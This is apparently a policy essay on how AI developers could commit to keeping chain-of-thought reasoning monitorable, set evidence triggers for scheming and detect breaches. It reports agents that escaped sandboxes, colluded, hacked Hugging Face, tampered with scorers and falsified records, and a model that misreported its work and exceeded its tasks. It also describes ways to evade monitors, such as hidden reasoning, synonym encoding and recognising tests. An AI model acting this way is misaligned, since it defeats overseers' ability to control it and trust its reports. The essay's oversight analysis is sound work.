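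OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what makes models' reasoning harder to monitor. Models that are better at predicting text after pre-training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase their control over what they write. The company concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, though it calls its two measures imperfect. None of these causes requires a grader to read the chain of thought, so the specimen commitment would not prevent any of them.

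Researchers' understanding of the causes is also changing quickly. The study behind the March figures found that one common form of reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning more than tenfold. By November, OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning can increase that control. A pledge that fixed a method for five years could easily lock in the wrong one. It might also rule out training the reasoning directly, which Korbak and colleagues think could make models safer. The specimen would allow such training only in experiments, at least until the first review.

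A promise about results would instead require each model to reach an agreed score on monitorability tests, however its developer trained it. A developer could use a looped architecture if its model passed, and would have a reason to fix causes of poor monitorability that nobody had thought to ban. Some of the tools already exist. OpenAI has released test data and code so that other developers can report scores, although some of its tests rely on private or restricted data. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a capable language model to cheaply score legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning includes the steps needed to reach the answer). *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for tests of what dangerous things a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

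*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators, covering how natural and faithful a model's reasoning is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning helps them do so. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes all four.

Developers who promise a score can train their models to meet it. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks clear and complete would probably raise its legibility score, but this kind of training also taught Baker and colleagues' agent to hide its intent. A results promise on its own would therefore encourage the practice that the specimen forbids. According to the roadmap, a model could also hide meaning in text that looks normal, for example in its choice between synonyms.

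Tests can miss damage even when nobody is gaming them. OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the training in which graders accidentally saw the reasoning. Redwood took this as moderately strong evidence that little had changed, but described a case that the score would not reveal. If a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and graders marked it down each time, it could learn to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same.

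The two kinds of promise also differ in how well a developer can predict its losses. Before signing, it can estimate what it would lose by keeping graders away from the chain of thought, but not what it would spend to reach a fixed score, because it learns the score only after paying for training. If the model fails, the developer may have to return to an earlier version or abandon the model. If more intelligent models are harder to monitor, a fixed minimum score would eventually stop signatories from building them, and few developers would sign a promise about training that carried that risk.

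Redwood's proposal suggests a way around this last problem. An assessor could measure how much a new method improves a model's performance without written reasoning, and compare that with how much it improves performance overall. The test would single out methods that mainly add hidden reasoning, and would not penalise a model just for being more capable. It would depend on finding a stable historical relationship between the two improvements.

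For now, binding developers to methods is safer than binding them to results, though they should publish their results too. Signatories can use the scores to see when a method has stopped working, and developers have less reason to train for a particular score if none is required. The specimen schedules a review for this after 12 months, but Astra followed GPT-5.4 Thinking by only six months, so a sharp fall in any signatory's scores should bring the review forward.

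## Adopting a practice once evidence of scheming crosses an agreed threshold

A developer that doubts its models will ever scheme has little reason to adopt costly preventive practices now, but it might still promise to adopt them if evidence of scheming appears. Such a promise needs an evidence trigger, which is a finding agreed in advance, such as a test result, that puts the duty into effect. Developers can also add a participation threshold, so that the duty begins only after enough of them have signed and the evidence trigger has been met.

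Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls these promises if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In his main example, a developer promises safeguards in case a model becomes able to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards must be in place by the time the model would give a malicious novice a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer must prevent users from getting this help and store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. If the safeguards aren't ready in time, the developer delays deployment or further development. A realistic test of the capability would be too dangerous, so developers use easier ones, such as questions about biology, and treat a poor score as evidence that the model is far from having it. Because these tests are rough, the duty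 can begin when they suggest that the capability is near.

Karnofsky points out that people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can accept the same commitment. Suppose a practice costs 2.5, as in the five-developer example. The expected cost is 0.05 for a developer that sees a 2% chance of the trigger firing and 1 for a developer that sees a 40% chance, but the second developer also sees a greater chance of needing the protection. The first developer signed because it thought the trigger was unlikely to fire, so it has a strong motive to dispute the evidence if the trigger does fire.

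Scheming is harder to test for than the capabilities Karnofsky uses as triggers, because a scheming model may behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. An if-then commitment on scheming might read: "If an outside assessor finds that any signatory's model acts covertly in more than 1% of runs of a shared test suite, all signatories will adopt the practice within 60 days, including in training already under way."

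A finding should bind all signatories, because if it bound only the developer whose model produced it, that developer would lose ground to its rivals by looking for evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that every frontier company should act as if the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had happened to it. Under a shared duty, however, a trailing developer could publish an alarming result about its own model to slow the leader, so an outside assessor would have to confirm the result.

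### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | Who runs the test | Who decides | How a developer could avoid finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action above a set rate in a shared test suite | An outside assessor with access to unreleased models | The assessor, by comparing the rate with the agreed number | Train the model on similar tests, or submit a different version |
| A second laboratory reproduces the finding | A rival or a public institute | A panel from neither laboratory | Refuse access, or withdraw the model first |
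| Interpretability evidence, from a model's internal computations | The developer's researchers, with an outside assessor checking their work | A panel of specialists | Do little of this research |
| A real incident | Nobody; investigators reconstruct what happened | Independent investigators, using an agreed list of acts | Keep few records, or treat the incident as an ordinary security fault |

A test suite gives the clearest evidence of whether a model has crossed the threshold, but chance still affects the result. Suppose an assessor runs 1,000 tests and the trigger fires if a model acts covertly in more than ten. A model whose true rate is 0.8% would fire the trigger about 18% of the time, and one whose true rate is 1.5% would pass about 12% of the time. If the second model's developer could make five fresh attempts and report only the best, it would have a 47% chance of passing. The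 agreement should therefore count every attempt, and require more tests if the parties care about small differences in rates.

Replication guards against a mistake by one laboratory, but it is slow and requires a developer to let outsiders study a model it may not have released. A rival asked to replicate a finding also has a stake in the result, because confirming the finding would oblige it to change its own training.

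Interpretability evidence could in principle reveal scheming in a model that behaves perfectly in every test. For example, researchers might find that internal activity associated with deception rises while the model writes something innocent. But specialists would often disagree about what such activity means, so few developers would want this evidence alone to trigger a costly safety practice.

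A real incident is harder to dismiss as an artefact of a test, but it also needs interpretation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks investigators should answer, including whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of the model colluded, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months. An agreement could require developers to adopt the practice once a short inquiry had established the basic facts, and leave the causes to be investigated later.

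### How much a positive test should change anyone's mind

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model schemes. A test catches 70% of schemers and wrongly flags 5% of other models. Among 1,000 such models, 100 scheme and the test flags 70 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 that don't. So about 61% of the 115 flagged models are schemers.

A second positive result raises the probability to about 96% if the two tests are independent. Each positive multiplies the odds by 14 (0.70/0.05), taking them from 1:9 to 14:9 after one positive and 196:9 after two.

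Requiring two positives instead of one also cuts false alarms from 5% of the models that don't scheme to 0.25%, but it lowers the share of schemers caught from 70% to 49%. A developer would want two positives if it worried more about adopting the practice needlessly than about missing a schemer.

Two tests are independent if the result of one would not help predict the result of the other for someone who already knew whether the model schemes. Repeating a flawed test does not give independent results. If an ambiguous instruction made an honest model look deceptive the first time, the model might well misread it again. Suppose an honest model flagged once has a 60% chance of being flagged again, and a schemer caught once has a 90% chance of being caught again. A second positive then multiplies the odds of scheming by only 1.5, which raises the probability from 61% to 70% rather than to 96%.

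Repeating the test on another company's similar model may not catch an error in the first result. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some train on the outputs of other companies' models, so both models may misread a scenario in the same way. A better second test would use different scenarios, different assessors and, if possible, a different kind of evidence.

The evidence is weaker still if models recognise tests. If schemers recognise half of the tests that would have caught them, and behave well in those, the catch rate falls from 70% to 35%. A positive result then raises the probability that a model is scheming to only 44%, and a clean result leaves it at 7%, compared with about 3% at the original catch rate. Requiring two positives would catch just 12% of schemers, even if recognising one test didn't help a model recognise the other. Apollo Research found that anti-scheming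 training made models more aware of being tested. This suggests that the catch rate could fall after developers respond to a trigger, when they most need to know whether the response has worked.

Passing a retest shouldn't by itself end the duty. At the original catch rate, a model that fails one test and passes a second, independent one still has a 33% chance of being a schemer, more than three times the starting probability.

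### When nobody knows where the danger begins

An experiment on climate bargaining suggests that people cooperate much better when they know exactly how much they have to do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few, a "catastrophe" took money from every member. Before contributing, the students made nonbinding proposals for a group target and nonbinding pledges of individual amounts.

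There were ten groups in each of four versions:

| What the group knew | Average chips contributed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It needed 150 chips to avoid losing €15 each | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
| It needed 150 chips to avoid losing €10 to €20 each | 156 | 10 of 10 avoided it |
| It needed 100 to 200 chips to avoid losing €15 each | 77 | None avoided it |
| It needed 100 to 200 chips to avoid losing €10 to €20 each | 80 | None avoided it |

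After the students had contributed, a spinning wheel determined the uncertain amounts. In the two versions with an unknown threshold, 16 of the 20 groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the other four faced at least an 80% risk of it.

The payoffs explain the difference. When a group needs exactly 150 chips and is on course to reach that number, a student who holds back one chip saves €1 and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The student who buys it spends €1 for an expected gain of €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 return on every chip. The group as a whole gains €2, so the students face a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that with a known threshold "nature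 herself enforces an agreement".

The students also kept their pledges less often when the threshold was uncertain. When they knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. When they knew only its range, 82% contributed less than they had pledged if the loss was fixed, and 75% did if the loss varied. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested smaller and larger ranges and found that behaviour changed sharply around the range at which theory predicts cooperation will fail. That range is about 16 chips with the payoffs of the 2012 game and a €15 loss.

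These results apply only partly to AI. Developers can agree on a precise number, such as covert action in 1% of tests, but this only sets when their duty begins, and the danger may begin at a different level. A student who held back a chip could cause the catastrophe, whereas a developer that ignored the 1% trigger would probably suffer no immediate harm, so it would need some other reason to comply. The experiment is more relevant to vague promises, such as doing "enough" to prevent scheming. Since nobody knows how much is enough, developers might pledge a lot and then do much less. Even there the comparison is loose, because the students played once, for small sums, and all faced the same costs.

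### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the tests, and 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason they gave in their chains of thought was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

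The Hugging Face incident would have set off a trigger based on real incidents if its list of acts included unauthorised access to another company's systems, but a trigger that required proof of scheming might have led to a long dispute. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, dismisses attempts to play the event down and treats it as a misaligned AI going rogue. *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue*, on Cal Newport's website, argues in effect that systems in this kind of test are designed to break into servers, and blames OpenAI's careless set-up.

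Opinions also shifted as more facts came out. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, who saw no sign of scheming and thought the models had pursued their assigned goal in an unexpected way. A week later, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not even have considered their actions cheating. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in late August, quotes an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" while reasoning about whether to continue.

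The METR and Redwood inquiry also found that agents tried to make their cheating look legitimate, and that more than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified records of what an agent had done. Greenblatt adds that the falsified records the investigators saw were trials of the technique and easy to notice, and that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The behaviour is best described as reward hacking (seeking a high score by unintended means), with some scheming against the scorer. It is not good evidence that the models were hiding a long-term aim from their developers.

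A test-suite trigger with a 1% limit might have fired if it counted falsified records. But the 7% figure comes from transcripts of an unusual episode with reduced safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would falsify records in a standard test. The investigators worked from the agents' actions and written reasoning, so their findings would not have met a requirement for interpretability evidence.

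Strict replication would have been difficult because the main model was internal and OpenAI quarantined it afterwards. A released OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, but two models from one company are weak evidence of a wider problem. Similar behaviour at other companies is stronger evidence, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

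OpenAI could have acted earlier. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. According to Axios, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the tests could continue. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board. A trigger that covered near misses could have fired in May, but only if the team had been required to report what it saw to someone outside the company.

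Developers can also limit what investigators find by choosing the dates they examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. The inquiry therefore did not cover the signs in May and June. An agreement would have to let the investigators set those dates.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. OpenAI based its decision on its own tests, without a public incident forcing it to act.

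A shared test suite might have caught this behaviour, but OpenAI's decision does not show that the model would have crossed any particular limit. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not name. Rivals could not have judged from this whether their own duty to act had begun. To work as a trigger, the finding would have to include the tests, the rates and the model version, at least in a confidential report to an assessor. Replicating the finding would have required access to the unreleased model. Neither news report mentions interpretability evidence.

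It is also unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra was scheming. A model may misreport its actions to hide them, or because it summarises long tasks badly. An assessor could help distinguish these causes by checking whether the errors mostly conceal forbidden actions, and whether they become more common when the model believes nobody will check. A trigger based on the rate of misreporting could fire before anyone had established the cause, which is an advantage if the practice is easy to adopt and a disadvantage if it is burdensome.

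### Waiting until it is too late

The most serious objection to evidence triggers is that clear evidence may arrive too late for developers to act on it. The Hugging Face incident was a warning partly because the agents made little effort to hide from people. A more capable model with a long-term aim might leave no such evidence until it could do much greater damage. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out dangerous capabilities completely, and that if-then commitments may not be ready in time if progress is very fast.

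Even after a warning sign, developers could take many months to produce a safer model. OpenAI dates the first message-board entry to 12 May, and the full reports came out three and a half months later, on 26 August. If an agreement allowed two more months to change training, and the next model took four months to train, the safer model would arrive more than nine months after the first sign. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months of his September essay, a similar swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet.

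Waiting has some value, though. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for developers to learn much from them about making later ones safe. Developers that wait may also avoid paying for a practice that addresses the wrong problem.

How long developers should wait depends on the cost of the practice and the harm it prevents. Suppose a practice costs 1 unit and prevents a loss only if the model schemes. At a 10% chance of scheming, it is worth adopting immediately if the loss would be more than 10 units. If one positive test raises that chance to 61%, the loss needs to be only about 1.6 units. If developers expect scheming to cause a catastrophe that would cost them far more than ten times the price of the practice, a trigger delays something they should already be doing. They might still insist on a trigger if most of the harm would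 fall on other people, but that is a reason for governments to require the practice sooner.

For practices that aren't worth adopting immediately, the requirements can increase with the evidence. After one positive test, or a few near misses within six months, signatories could be required to monitor the model more closely and keep graders away from the chain of thought. After a second, independent positive test, they could be required to give up a more capable architecture. Starting the less demanding duties early would also give assessors time to look for the stronger evidence while the model was still in testing.

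Developers could also reverse the condition, so that the practice begins on a fixed date unless they produce good evidence that it isn't needed. A developer that didn't look for scheming would then have to adopt the practice. But scheming models can often recognise tests, so a clean result is poor evidence of safety. The practice would therefore begin in most cases, and developers that had hoped never to adopt it would be less willing to sign.

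## Detecting defection, and what delay does to an agreement

A developer that secretly breaks an agreement gains until the other parties find out and respond. The longer this detection lag, the more tempting it is to cheat. Suppose the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma arrive every month. Each developer gets 3 (R) while both keep to the practice. A secret defector gets 5 (T) until the other developer discovers the defection and drops the practice too, after which both get 1 (P).

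A developer gives less weight to later months than to the current one. Let δ (delta) be the weight it gives to next month relative to this one. If δ is 0.95, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.95 now if it comes next month, and 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, if it comes the month after. A payoff of 1 every month forever, starting this month, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 20. Complying forever yields 3 a month, so it is worth 3 × 20, or 60.

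If a defection stays hidden for 12 months, those months account for about 9.2 of the 20 and all later months for 10.8. The defector gets 5 × 9.2 plus 1 × 10.8, or about 57, which is less than it would get by complying. If the defection stays hidden for 18 months, the defector gets about 68, which is more than it would get by complying.

For a lag of L months, the months after discovery make up a share δ^L of the total weight. A defector's average payoff is therefore T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L. Compliance pays if R is at least this large, which rearranges to:

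δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a defector gains each month while hidden, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls on discovery. Here the fraction is 2/4, and 0.95^L falls to one half after about 13.5 months, which is the longest lag at which the agreement holds.

The limit is much shorter if the race might end soon. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that one developer wins outright and the monthly payoffs stop. A later month then counts only if the race is still going, so δ becomes 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, and the longest tolerable lag falls to about 4.4 months. The limit may be even shorter, because cheating could improve a developer's chance of winning and the formula leaves out the value of winning.

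The limit also depends on how much a defector gains:

| Defector's monthly payoff (T) | Longest tolerable lag, δ = 0.95 | Longest tolerable lag, δ = 0.855 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 31 months | 10 months |
| 5 | 13.5 months | 4.4 months |
| 10 | 4.9 months | 1.6 months |

OpenAI's graders gave almost the same rewards when they were accidentally able to read the chain of thought as when they weren't. A developer may therefore gain little by secretly breaking a rule against rewarding the chain of thought, and a fairly slow check might be enough. A looped architecture that needed a tenth of the computing power would be far more tempting, and assessors would have to discover it within weeks.

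If a developer breaches the agreement during training, delay in detecting the breach starts to matter when the developer first benefits from the model, which may be months later. An assessor who finds the breach before then can prevent any gain. But if the developer is allowed to keep using the model after the breach is discovered, it keeps gaining until its rivals catch up.

### Catching cheats by chance

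Detection is rarely certain, so the parties also need to know how likely it must be to deter cheating. Cheating for a month gains a developer 2. If the others catch it, it loses 2 in every later month, a total loss worth about 11.8 now when δ is 0.855. Cheating therefore benefits the developer unless the chance of discovery is at least 2/11.8, or about 17% a month. When δ is 0.95, a chance of about 5% is enough to deter it.

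Fixed inspection dates make cheating easier. In the specimen commitment described earlier, an assessor inspects reward code every six months. A developer that broke the rule the day after an inspection would have almost six months before the next one. If the race might end soon, the longest detection delay at which the agreement would hold is 4.4 months. Unannounced inspections averaging one every five months would give a 20% chance of discovery each month, if they always caught a breach.

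### Why training practices are hard to observe

A promise to halt a large training run is comparatively easy to check. Thousands of chips have to stop or switch to other work, and many employees and suppliers would know if they didn't. A promise not to release a model is even easier to check, because customers would see the release.

A developer may need to change only a few lines of code to break the rule against rewarding the chain of thought. A grader normally receives the model's final answer. If an engineer sends it the full transcript instead, the chain of thought can start to affect rewards. Training still uses roughly the same chips for the same time, and the finished model may show little trace of the change. Even if the model's monitorability score fell, the developer could blame a new architecture or better pre-training.

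Developers can also breach an agreement by accident and may take months to notice. Anthropic's error with Claude Mythos Preview had already affected Opus 4.6. The company released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview in April, so the error probably went unnoticed for months.

A cheat could therefore claim that a deliberate breach was an accident, and would always have that excuse if the agreement forgave every accident. But if the agreement treated every accident as cheating, honest developers would have a reason to hide their mistakes. The specimen's 14-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the accident, so a developer could keep it from starting by not looking. Compulsory automatic scans, like the ones that revealed OpenAI's own errors, would largely prevent this. The parties could also treat a second error of the same kind within a year as a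 breach, whatever caused it.

### Five ways to detect a breach

The lags in this table are rough estimates.

| Method | What it can show | Likely lag | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Training plans, data, code and staff discussions | Days to months | Too few people to follow every training run |
| Code and log audits | How the developer computed rewards and what graders received | Until the next audit, plus time to search | Missing or altered records |
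| Tests of the finished model | How readable its reasoning is and how it behaves | Often months after the breach | Permitted methods can produce the same results |
| Computing records | How many chips ran, and for how long | Weeks | They don't show what earned a reward |
| Whistleblowers | Intentions, and anything missing from the records | Unpredictable | Few people may know, and they may fear for their jobs |

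Audits can be slow even when a company wants to find the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. But the search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering files for METR, and the transcripts contained a fourth incident from January, about seven months earlier.

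Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first pass flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed. The review found all four known incidents again and no others as severe or worse. An auditor therefore needs a complete list of the records as well as a good way to search them. If the aim is to catch scheming, the auditor should also use another company's model for at least some of the search, since a scheming model might overlook evidence against itself.

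A developer could make its records harder to alter unnoticed by giving the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its reward code before each training run. The fingerprint is a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. It doesn't prove that the developer used that code in training, so the auditor could also rerun a short, randomly chosen stretch of training from a saved copy of the model and check whether the results roughly match.

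Tests of finished models are most useful when a practice visibly affects behaviour, and they cover only the models that assessors receive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had built three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. An assessor who tested only public models would have missed all three, even if they were producing training data for later models.

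Computing records are more useful for checking compliance with a pause, or with a limit on the size of training runs, than with a rule about rewards. The specimen commitment lets monitors, but not graders, read the chain of thought. Both use about the same computing power, so an auditor has to trace what happens to the monitor's findings. Unusually heavy computation for each word a model writes could suggest a looped architecture, but a larger ordinary model produces the same pattern.

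Employees often know about a problem first, as an OpenAI team did when it noticed the agents' message board in May. Letting employees report directly to an outside assessor could keep their warnings from getting lost inside the company. Those who hold shares may still stay quiet about a breach that makes their company more valuable, and members of a small team may fear that managers will guess who reported it.

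Combining methods can make up for the weakness of each one. Five independent methods that each had a 5% chance of catching a breach in a given month would together have a 23% chance, above the 17% that the agreement needs. In practice the methods aren't independent, because evaluators, auditors and automated scanners rely on many of the same logs. All three could miss a breach that never appeared in those logs, so whistleblowers and interviews, which don't depend on the logs, are worth more than their individual detection rates suggest.

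### METR's access at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer. Amodei calls such access the key to verifying any commitment to slow AI development, and compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He wants them to examine training processes as well as finished models. They would need to examine the training process to detect a breach of a commitment about how models are trained.

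In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access of this kind. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, sets out the main terms:

- Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.
- They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.
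- Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.
- METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

These terms suit a rule about rewards better than a rule about architecture. METR's team could ask to see what graders receive, but it couldn't directly check whether a model uses loops to reason internally. Interviews with staff, which Redwood Research proposed, could provide some of that information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

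METR also keeps the team's work from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. An agreement among several developers could use similar barriers. One organisation could use separate teams to apply the same standard to every developer, and tell the other signatories only whether each had complied.

The size of the team is a more obvious weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says six people can't audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company sells security services, but the concern is reasonable. A team could cover far more training runs if it only had to check one clearly defined practice than if it had to assess every risk as well.

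Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. It has designed three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, is at that level. Anthropic is also working with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Developers that wanted to rely on each other's evaluators would have to agree on both, because the agreement would be weakest where evaluators had the least access.

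Evaluators may also lack independence, since developers choose them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. A developer could still replace an evaluator it found too strict, unless the agreement gave that power to someone else.

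### What METR has found

Anthropic had let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. The study began before the embedded team's work and was separate from it, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explains in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

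They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Faster progress leaves less time to detect a defection. If it raised the monthly chance of the race ending from 10% to 20%, the longest tolerable lag in the example would fall from 4.4 months to 2.5.

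Inside access also changed METR's view of Anthropic's published claims. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. For the August report, METR could read a private version and other internal data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

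*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The public one stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private one gave a central estimate just below two and noted that the true figure might be higher. Rivals who had only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the threshold had been crossed.

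Outsiders still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check but thinks they were the right decision. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this study, which gave it broader redaction rights than it had with the embedded team.

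A conditional commitment would face the same problem, because evidence of a breach might reveal a valuable training method. METR could still publish its main conclusions, so a workable compromise might be an agreement that lets a developer redact technical details but not the verdict on whether it complied. Rivals would then have to trust the assessor's judgement.

Even weaker terms can produce a useful review if the developer cooperates. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, under terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic did not veto the review or redact any of it. But a developer that had broken its promise would be much more likely to use a veto, so rivals can take little reassurance from a veto that goes unused while everyone behaves well.

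### Access at OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Tom's Hardware reported that in mid-October the company had not yet presented a plan for embedded evaluators, although its chief executive had backed the idea. According to NDTV, both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

OpenAI later reached agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, which will assess the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's pilot is about the incentives that training gives models, so it is more relevant to scheming than METR's study of research speed at Anthropic. But a developer could wait for a four-month pilot to end before breaking a rule, or break it in a smaller training run that nobody was assessing. A conditional commitment would need to give assessors access to every run it covered, for as long as the commitment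 lasted.

### False accusations and unclear evidence

If compliance checks sometimes lead to false accusations, an agreement can collapse even though nobody has broken it. If five developers each face a 2% chance of a false accusation every month, and any accusation ends the agreement, it has a 70% chance of collapsing within a year.

False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply. An honest developer may suffer the same consequences as one that cheats, and a developer that expects the agreement to collapse soon anyway has less to lose by cheating. In the example with δ at 0.855, if a developer has a 2% chance each month of being wrongly accused, the required chance of catching it when it does cheat rises from 17% to 21%. Each additional percentage point of false alarms raises the requirement by two points.

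If cheating is rare, most accusations may be false. Suppose 2% of inspections involve a developer that has cheated, and the inspector catches 80% of those developers but wrongly accuses 5% of honest ones. About a quarter of the accusations are then correct. Rivals that know this may ignore a true accusation, and the developer that cheated can plausibly call it a mistake.

METR's study shows how unclear even inside evidence can be. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Bot Mutiny reports that estimates of how fast Anthropic's models were improving ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis. If developers had agreed to a limit of 1.5 times, the choice of method would have determined whether Anthropic was found in breach.

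A rule such as "no grader receives the chain of thought" is easier to judge, because an assessor can look for specific text in specific files. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people talk about verification as if the science were further along than it is. Companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught a model to game them. This is a further reason to start with promises about methods, because an assessor can confirm that a developer kept the rule about graders without settling whether the model is safe.

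The first sign of a breach should start a private inquiry rather than release the other developers from their duties. The assessor could ask for an explanation, inspect the original records and seek a second kind of evidence, such as interviews to corroborate the logs. But the suspected developer may be gaining an advantage during the inquiry. If the longest tolerable lag is 4.4 months, and noticing the breach and investigating it take two months each, the other developers have less than two weeks to respond.

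The agreement could allow more time for an inquiry by requiring the developer to hold back the suspect model, including from internal use, until the inquiry ends. Rivals would then be tempted to make accusations just to delay a competitor's release, so only the assessor should be able to order a hold.

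## Why dropping safety is a weak punishment, and what could replace it

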